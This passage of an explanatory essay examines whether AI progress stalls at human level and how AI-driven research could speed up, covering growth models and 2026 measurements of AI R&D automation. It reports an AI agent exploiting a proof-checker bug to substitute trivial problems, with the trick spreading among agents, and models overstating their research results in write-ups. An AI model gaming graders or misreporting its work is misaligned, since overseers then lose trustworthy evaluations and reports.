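They are probably right about the outcome, but that outcome would not show a ceiling at human level. No individual from before Newton's time could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries after Newton, and many experiments, to reach general relativity. The thought experiment compares one model with a whole scientific tradition, and the model cannot make observations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a fairer test, in which an AI is given the information Einstein had in the early 1900s to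 see whether it comes up with general relativity. In 2025 he said that AI clearly could not yet do this.

Genewein and colleagues also reply that even if the barrier held each model at about human level, large groups of models might still go far beyond it. They add that if new concepts have to come from contact with the world, AI could learn from sensors and experiments. Experiments on chemical reactions and living organisms take time, however, so AI that learned this way could form new concepts only as fast as it could test them. Science has always worked under that limit without stopping at any fixed level.

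### Human graders

Training and testing an AI both require a way to tell good work from bad. While AI is weaker than people, experts can write the answers or judge the results. Once it is stronger, experts may no longer recognise the better of two answers, and there are no human solutions to compare the answers with. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Testing an AI against the huge groups of experts in their definition of ASI would also be unrealistic.

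Faulty grading can also do more harm than no grading. An AI trained extensively against an imperfect grader learns whatever the grader rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. In a 2026 case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others.

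Competition is one way to measure ability above human level. Chess programs play each other, so their ratings kept rising long after humans could no longer judge their moves. AI could also write tests for other AI, or researchers could measure an AI's contribution to an open-ended goal such as scientific progress. Such contributions are rare, so this measure would be slow and noisy. Nobody yet has a practical test of general ability above human level.

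The problem need not appear exactly at human level either. People can often recognise a solution they could not have found, so their grading should remain useful for some distance above their own ability, though how far probably depends on the task.

### The mathematics results of 2026

In 2026 AI went beyond the best human work in a field with few proofs of comparable difficulty. Anthropic reported in August that its model Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but had found a new result about the related zeta function while trying. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude.

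Computers finished checking a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before mathematicians had a complete account of it they could read. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four machine checks, which all finished without errors the next day. They covered all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and included a second, independently written checker. A guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but its argument for the central inequality still relied on thirteen unproved assumptions.

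This is strong evidence that AI progress does not generally stop at human level. The training data did not contain a proof, because nobody had one, and Claude did not need human graders who could follow all 17 million lines. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that a large group of agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and that OpenAI also stated it entirely in Lean.

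The results are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier. Alpöge chose the initial approach and describes the proof as a descendant of an earlier argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, although Claude supplied many of the decisive ideas. Genewein and colleagues distinguish exploring an existing set of concepts from creating a new one, and they class AI's new theorems as exploration. The proof may therefore be compatible with Lerchner's barrier. If so, the barrier does not limit AI to human level in any ordinary sense, because it allows work that no human had managed in 167 years.

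Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a computer can easily check whether a proof is valid. Most work has no such test. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a contract is well drafted, and a company may need years to find out whether its strategy was sound. Even in mathematics, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, as Rubinstein did for the five theorems in the Lean proof. AI could go far beyond human level where computers can check the answers while advancing slowly elsewhere.

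### Why there is no single date of crossing

AI's progress has been very uneven across tasks. It matched or passed the best humans at checkers in 1994, at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017, a span of 23 years for just three board games. A general system will be similarly uneven across many more tasks, and any date for reaching human level depends on how one combines those tasks.

Suppose AI overtakes the median person on one more of ten equally important tasks each year from 2019 to 2028. If human level requires six of the ten tasks, AI reaches it in 2024. If it requires nine, AI reaches it in 2027, and if it requires all ten, in 2028. Replacing two or three of the tasks could shift all of these dates.

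*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds can be ranked on a single scale, and points out that without such a ranking we can't say that intelligence grows exponentially. The Legg-Hutter score provides one, but two systems with the same score may be good at entirely different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the unevenness of AI's abilities is a basic property of AI or only a result of comparing it with people.

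AI reaches human level at different times on different tasks. If progress on each task slowed once AI matched the people who supplied the data and the grades, growth in a combined score would slow gradually over many years, without a clear change at the date when AI reached human level overall. It is therefore better to look for a special point one task at a time, by comparing the rates of progress below and above human level, as the chess ratings allow.

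### Whether progress could stop exactly there

Genewein and colleagues consider a stall exactly at human level implausible because several obstacles would all have to be insurmountable. They concede that the abstraction barrier gives the idea some support. They expect that even if individual models stopped improving, large groups of copies would still outperform people, at least in quantity of work.

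The obstacles are less independent than this argument implies. The data, the concepts and the grades all come from people, so a training method that needs people might face all three problems at once. Groups of models would also face the evaluation problem, because somebody still has to judge their output. These points make a slowdown around human level more plausible in work without checkable answers, but they do not make a complete stop likely, since AI has already surpassed the best humans in chess, Go and parts of mathematics.

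## Working out whether reaching human level fixes the rate of later progress

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that the rate at which AI improves equals the effort that goes into designing better AI, adjusted for quality, divided by the resistance to improvement. Resistance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Human level is not a term in this relation, so reaching it could change the rate of later progress only by changing the effort or the resistance.

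### Effort divided by resistance

The relation is true by definition, because Bostrom measures resistance as effort per unit of intelligence. It gives a forecast only with assumptions about how both quantities change. Suppose AI does all the design work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence:

- If resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and intelligence grows linearly.
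- If resistance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement rises with the square of intelligence, which produces hyperbolic growth.

The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that in Bostrom's model with falling resistance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months, and inferred that resistance was falling as the systems became more powerful. Thorstad replies that hardware improved at about that speed but intelligence did not.

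### Proportionate gains

Chalmers assumed that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He used this assumption for the last step of his argument, from AI more intelligent than any human to AI vastly beyond that. Under this assumption, an AI 10% more intelligent than its predecessor could design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations at 10% each, AI would be about 117 times as intelligent as at the start.

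Even a small departure from proportionality can put a limit on growth. If AI first improves by 10% and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before (9%, then 8.1%, and so on), its intelligence never exceeds about 2.65 times the starting level. With exact proportionality, growth is exponential if every generation takes a year. Growth is hyperbolic only if the time between generations also shrinks fast enough that the total time is finite.

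Chalmers supported the premise with one example. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains stay proportionate through many generations. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

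### The standard model

Growth economists use a model that separates the ability to do research from the difficulty of what remains to be discovered. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the version that researchers apply to AI:

rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. One measure is how little computation it needs to reach a given level of capability.
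- E is the research effort.
- λ (lambda) is the benefit of applying more effort at once. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, it makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they do not get harder.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, E^λ ÷ A^β. Like Bostrom's fraction, this has effort on top and difficulty underneath.

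While people do the research, effort depends on hiring. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows as the software improves. Steady growth requires effort to keep growing, and software then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is the return to research effort. If it is 2, each doubling of effort doubles software quality twice.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many copies run, so effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

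Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.7, this factor is 0.87 when β is 0.5 and 1.15 when β is 0.9. The table shows how many years a given number of doublings takes if the first takes one year.

| Doublings | Software quality | Each takes 0.87 times as long | All take the same time | Each takes 1.15 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
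| 10 | about 1,000 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 7.2 | 20 | 102 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 7.6 | 30 | 435 |

In the accelerating case, the infinite series of doublings, including the first, takes a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. In the slowing case, progress never stops, but a millionfold improvement takes a century. The accelerating case completes its second doubling only about three months sooner than the slowing one.

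The return to research effort determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. With λ at 0.14 and β at 0.1, the return is 1.4, the same as in the accelerating case above, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the full series takes about 37 years instead of 7.7. When λ is low, adding researchers who work in parallel helps little, which is why Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats limits on parallel work as a possible cause of delay.

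Researchers usually estimate the return by checking whether software quality has historically grown faster than the effort put into it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers and finds that software quality has probably grown faster. If the same return held after full automation, AI progress would accelerate even with fixed computing power. But this measure leaves out the computing power researchers use for experiments, which has also grown quickly, so it may overstate the return.

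Growth can accelerate before AI does all the research. If a 1% improvement in AI raises total research effort by only *s*%, the condition for acceleration becomes *s* × λ/β > 1. With a return (λ/β) of 1.4, *s* must exceed about 0.71. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), as AI replaces people on more tasks, each software advance will speed up a larger share of research, so *s* should rise over time.

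### Burtsev's reproduction number

The standard model assumes that better software helps research immediately and in full. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. Burtsev's model has four main quantities:

- The recursive gain, *a*, is how much a small rise in AI capability could increase the productivity of later AI research.
- The surviving fraction, χ (chi), is the part of that gain that makes it through testing, training and deployment into the next system.
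- The research difficulty, σ (sigma), is how much the same small rise in capability reduces productivity by using up the easier improvements.
- The delay, τ (tau), is the time before an improvement in AI makes research more productive.

The surviving fraction does not measure how independently AI works. It can be high when people check and integrate AI's contributions efficiently, and low when a fully autonomous system produces work that fails evaluation.

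The realised gain is the recursive gain multiplied by the fraction that survives. Dividing it by the difficulty gives the reproduction number, R = χ*a* ÷ σ. For example, if the recursive gain is 8 and three quarters of it survives, the realised gain is 6. If the difficulty is 4, a rise of 0.01 in capability makes research about 6% more productive through better AI and 4% less productive because the remaining problems are harder. R is then 1.5. Because R is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, whereas it would shrink if R were below 1.

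In the standard model, with AI doing all the research and no losses or delay, R is λ/β, which is 1.4 in the accelerating case above and 0.78 in the slowing one.

In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more money, staff or computing power speeds up progress without changing R, because it scales the gain and the difficulty equally. Delay limits the speed of amplification, because a small gain cannot grow by more than a factor of R per cycle, however fast the research goes. With an R of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, it can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year. Amplification can also be so slow that a small gain takes about 47 years to double, as happens if R is 1.1, difficulty is 4 and capability rises by 0.04 a year. AI could therefore pass the feedback threshold without anyone seeing a change in its rate of progress.

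Burtsev's worked example puts current capability at 0, AGI at 0.5, ASI at 0.8 and the limit of the present research approach at 1. Difficulty is 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* is capability, so it rises steeply near the limit. The table shows R when the realised gain stays at 6.

| Capability | 0 (today) | 0.5 (AGI) | 0.67 | 0.8 (ASI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research difficulty | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| R | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 |

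AI is self-amplifying before it reaches AGI and remains so until 0.67, partway to ASI. Nothing special happens at the AGI mark. A new research approach could start another period of self-amplification by raising the limit. If a breakthrough raised the limit from 1 to 1.5 when AI was at the ASI mark, difficulty would drop from 10 to 2.9 and R would rise to 2.1.

Burtsev then simulated several strengths of recursive gain. In every simulation, the delay is half a year, and the surviving fraction starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI improves. The highest R in each row of the table follows from the formula.

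| Recursive gain | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback shortens the interval from AGI to ASI much more than it shortens the time to AGI. This is true even with a gain of 0.5, when AI never becomes self-amplifying. With a gain of 3, AI is self-amplifying only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the capability scale, well before AGI, but feedback still cuts the time from AGI to ASI to a sixth. With a gain of 15, AI remains self-amplifying (R above 1) past both AGI and ASI.

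Burtsev presents these as illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the recursive gain, the surviving fraction or the difficulty. The 24 years to AGI come from surveys in which experts put its arrival at around 2050. The 72 years depend on the assumed shape of the difficulty curve. If difficulty were 1/(1 − *x*), the same 24 years to AGI would imply an interval of about 32 years with no feedback.

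### Laboratories that amplify each other's gains

AI companies learn from each other's papers, software, products and former employees. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be self-amplifying even if none of them is on its own.

Suppose three laboratories each have an R of 0.6, so a gain at any of them would shrink by 40% per cycle if it stayed there. But each gain also produces a gain 0.25 times as large at each of the other two. If all three start with a gain of 1, each has a gain of 1.1 in the next cycle, 0.6 from its own work and 0.25 from each of the others, so the gains grow by 10% per cycle. When the laboratories differ, the combined R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that lists how much each contributes to itself and to the others.

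Burtsev compared three invented arrangements. Secretive laboratories took 6.1 years to get from the first AGI to the first ASI. An open research community took 2.8 years, with 20% less effort than the laboratories. Rival national blocs put in 20% more effort and reached AGI soonest, but then needed 4.5 years because advances spread slowly between them. These figures are hypothetical, like the earlier ones, but an inspector who measured each laboratory separately could find every R below 1 and wrongly conclude that AI had not passed the feedback threshold.

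### Economic versions of the condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) applies similar mathematics to branches of research. Progress in one branch helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation calibrated to AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Software feedback that is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself could therefore still produce it in combination with hardware research and investment.

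Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for a version of the condition that researchers can measure. They show that even full automation of AI research would not bring about Good's intelligence explosion if ideas got harder to find too quickly or if something else held the research up. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

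1. the return to research effort
2. the proportional rise in research effort from one more unit of AI capability
3. the number of units of capability gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms

They set the return at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5, which means a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index. For progress to be self-amplifying, those 0.065 points would have to raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point.

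The available evidence suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, a compound gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the benefit per point has been rising, so AI could pass the threshold soon.

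This result depends heavily on the assumed return. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With effort still tripling, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But companies have sharply increased their use of AI in research, so effort may now be more than tripling, which would raise the threshold again. The calibration is therefore too uncertain to show which side of the feedback threshold AI is on.

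Cunningham and colleagues also describe how acceleration could end early, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and a hundredfold improvement makes it 1.98 times as efficient. However much that process improves, training can't become more than twice as efficient until AI starts to improve the other one.

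Progress could also accelerate only in certain abilities. AI might rapidly improve at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving much at other work. Such an AI would speed up its own improvement but still fall short of ASI.

All these papers reach much the same condition, but their agreement is weak evidence that AI will meet it. They make similar assumptions about how research effort and difficulty combine, so they would all be wrong if those assumptions failed.

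### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will grow exponentially or hyperbolically until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers published a model in which the world's population grew hyperbolically and became infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Genewein and colleagues, who take rapid self-improvement seriously, agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption.

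Thorstad's most important specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with AI would not remove it.

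The standard model already includes the fall in research productivity, and that fall does not by itself show that returns to research effort in AI software are below 1. In semiconductors, chip capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of capacity. The return to effort was far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find. Returns in AI software may be lower than in semiconductors.

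Thorstad also cites bottlenecks as a reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough, but a few tasks that are hard to automate would be enough to break that condition. Thorstad adds that energy, capital and the laws of physics will eventually limit progress. Nobody in this debate disputes that, but the limits could lie below ASI or far above it.

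He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, a conclusion few people would accept.

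Part of this objection depends on the choice of scale. A 400-point lead in chess ratings corresponds to odds of ten to one, so ratings that rise linearly imply odds that rise exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues point out that rescaling the measure of capability does not affect their condition for acceleration. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to distrust claims that AI will be a thousand times more intelligent than people, but it does not show that feedback in AI research is too weak to amplify gains.

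*Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson in reply to Thorstad and other sceptics, concludes that both weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis deserve serious attention. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position. It argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could change AI's capabilities enough to affect safety within a short time.

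Much of the disagreement depends on how far ASI is from AGI. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. In the table of doublings, five doublings take 3.9 years if progress accelerates and 6.7 years if it slows, while twenty take 7.2 years and 102 years. Nobody knows how many doublings of software quality separate ASI from AGI, but if it is only a few, AI could reach ASI within a few years even if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns.

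### When AI takes over the research

In none of these models does reaching human level by itself fix the rate of later progress. Progress could speed up, continue at a steady rate or slow down, depending on the return to research effort and how much of the research AI does. But reaching a certain level of ability could change that return or AI's share of the research.

The rate of later progress probably depends most on when AI can replace AI researchers, which could happen before or after AGI. The median person cannot do AI research, so a system could match the median person on most tasks and contribute little to its own improvement. Another system could be an excellent AI researcher and still fail at many things that most people can do.

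Replacing human researchers with AI could make progress much faster even without crossing the feedback threshold. Suppose a company replaces its 1,000 researchers with AI that does the work of 100,000. In the standard model with λ at 0.7, progress immediately becomes about 25 times as fast. If β is 0.9, as in the slowing case, each doubling still takes 1.15 times as long as the last. But if a doubling used to take a year, the first ten would take about ten months altogether, and progress would not slow to its old rate until software had doubled about 23 times. The calculation assumes that the AI has enough computing power for its experiments, that λ stays the same when research effort rises a hundredfold, and that improvements come into use immediately, any of which could be false.

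Companies are unlikely to replace all their researchers at once. If AI takes over one task after another, the same increase in effort could be spread over years, though not necessarily evenly. By Thorstad's arithmetic on bottlenecks, automating 90% of the work can make research at most ten times as fast, and automating 99% at most a hundred times as fast. AI's share of research could therefore rise steadily while most of the acceleration came near the end.

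## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

AI can take over much of a laboratory's work without making progress much faster. Estimating the feedback requires tracking four quantities in order: the share of work delegated to AI, the time this saves, the share of the results that reach the next model, and the effect on the pace of progress.

Suppose AI takes over 60% of a team's work and does it ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 46, so the team produces about 2.2 times as many results. If only half of the additional results pass testing and reach the next model, useful output is about 1.6 times what it was. The team also needs chips to test its ideas, so if it has no more chips than before, progress might become only 1.3 times as fast.

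### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects of that automation. Several concern human oversight. The table matches others to the four quantities.

| Quantity | Possible measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work delegated | How researchers spend their time, how much computing power AI workers use, which actions AI may take without approval | AI may do many tasks that matter little |
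| Time saved | Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; staff surveys | Trials cost a lot, and people misjudge their own speed |
| Share of results that reach the next model | The proportion of AI-generated code and analyses with defects | A result can be free of defects and still useless |
| Pace of progress | The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score | The cause may be something other than AI |

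None of the 14 measures includes the share of AI-generated results that ends up in the next model, which is the surviving fraction in Burtsev's formula for the reproduction number R. A company could measure this share by recording who or what proposed each change to its training methods and how much each change helped.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together because each can be misleading on its own. For example, computing's share of research spending rises when AI replaces staff, but it also rises when a company buys more chips. If the company also had fewer researchers and used more of its chips to run AI workers, automation would be a more likely explanation.

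Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some figures of this kind. OpenAI's include how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths and how often people have to step in. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has said at what level of any measure it would limit automation.

### Anthropic's figures on delegated work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers AI's share of research and development, human oversight of AI agents, and the use of computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

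The estimate builds on a list by the research group Epoch AI. The list divides an AI company's work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and gives each task an automation level from 0 to 5. Epoch AI compiled the list from published research and brainstorming, and called it a first attempt. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Models may misjudge how much of the work their other copies lead. The percentage also depends on how the list divides the work, because a list with many coding tasks gives AI a larger share than one that treats coding as a single task. These problems affect the level more than the trend, as long as the method stays the same. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings, but the true share in August could have been well above or below a quarter.

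The two figures are a weak basis for predicting how the share will change. It will reach 51% in February 2027 if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but about 92% if it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does.

### Tests on whole research projects

Two outside tests gave AI agents a research problem to solve on their own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

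Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that no program can score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

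The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were close to the human researchers' ideas, but they tested them on small, artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

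Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The models are no longer the newest, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

These failures are compatible with Anthropic's 26%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering and research. If AI is good at the engineering and poor at the research, it could lead a quarter of all the work while people still choose the questions and decide what the results mean. Anthropic similarly said in April that AI's contribution was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

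### Time saved and how to misread it

Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked out what this could imply about research output. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else:

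research output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code then raises research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. In this formula, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If it could not, researchers who used their time sensibly would have stopped at twice as much code, because any more would have been useless.

AI-assisted code may also be longer than code written for the same purpose without AI. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this using a middle value of 1.83, which leaves 4.4 times as much code. Kwa calculates that this would raise research output by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1, though Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

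Other common indicators are at least as easy to misread:

- The share of code that AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one such figure. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it cheap to produce code of very little value.
- What staff say about their own speed. Open-source developers in METR's 2025 study thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged a survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing.
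- Trials of time saved. These probably now err in the opposite direction. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trials miss tasks on which AI saves the most time.
- Papers accepted by conferences. A developer can generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues add that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted ones.
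- Benchmark scores. Real research has vaguer goals and takes longer than most test tasks. Chan and colleagues warn that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

### From faster work to faster progress

In September 2026 Narayanan objected that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress. The figures on code support this. Kwa converts the 2.8-fold rise in research output into overall progress with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

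speed-up in progress = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code has shrunk to less than a doubling.

Nobody knows how much faster AI would have to make researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and rejects a much higher estimate by Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that because better algorithms are only one source of progress, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easier ideas run out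 sooner when progress is faster.

| Source | Speed-up in labour that doubles the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, as Kwa uses it | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | about 5 |
| Cotra | about 10 |
| Anthropic | about 40 (roughly ten times the fourfold gain that its staff reported) |

Measuring the pace of progress directly is therefore better. The fullest attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

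Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, possibly because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models.

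METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, if the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

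Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2.

Anthropic's staff now informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. If they are right, and METR is right that AI has nearly doubled the pace, then Anthropic's figure of about 40 was much too high and Cotra's was closer.

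Narayanan's objection is a good reason to reject any forecast that relies only on how much work AI does. The dates also support it, because METR found faster progress from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. The early acceleration must therefore have come from AI's help with work that people led, or from something other than AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. But the objection does not count against METR's main estimate, which is based on how much the models improved, not on how much work AI did. By November 2026, the evidence favoured the view that AI was speeding up progress at one leading company, at least on tasks with clear answers.

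### The last human steps

Thorstad's arithmetic on bottlenecks gave a ceiling for research in which the automated work takes no time at all. Suppose instead that AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people did. If *s* is the share that AI does, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/100)

The table applies this to a project that took people 100 days.

| Share of work automated | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
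|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74 | 0.26 | 74.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 25 | 0.75 | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 2 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Automating the first nine-tenths of the work makes research 9 times as fast, and automating the last tenth multiplies that speed by 11. Steady automation could therefore speed up research modestly for years and then very sharply.

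The best argument that full human-level ability matters is that an AI lacking one necessary skill still needs a person, whose speed then limits the whole process. That limit disappears when AI acquires the skill. However, the threshold is the ability to do every task in AI research, which AI could reach before or after AGI.

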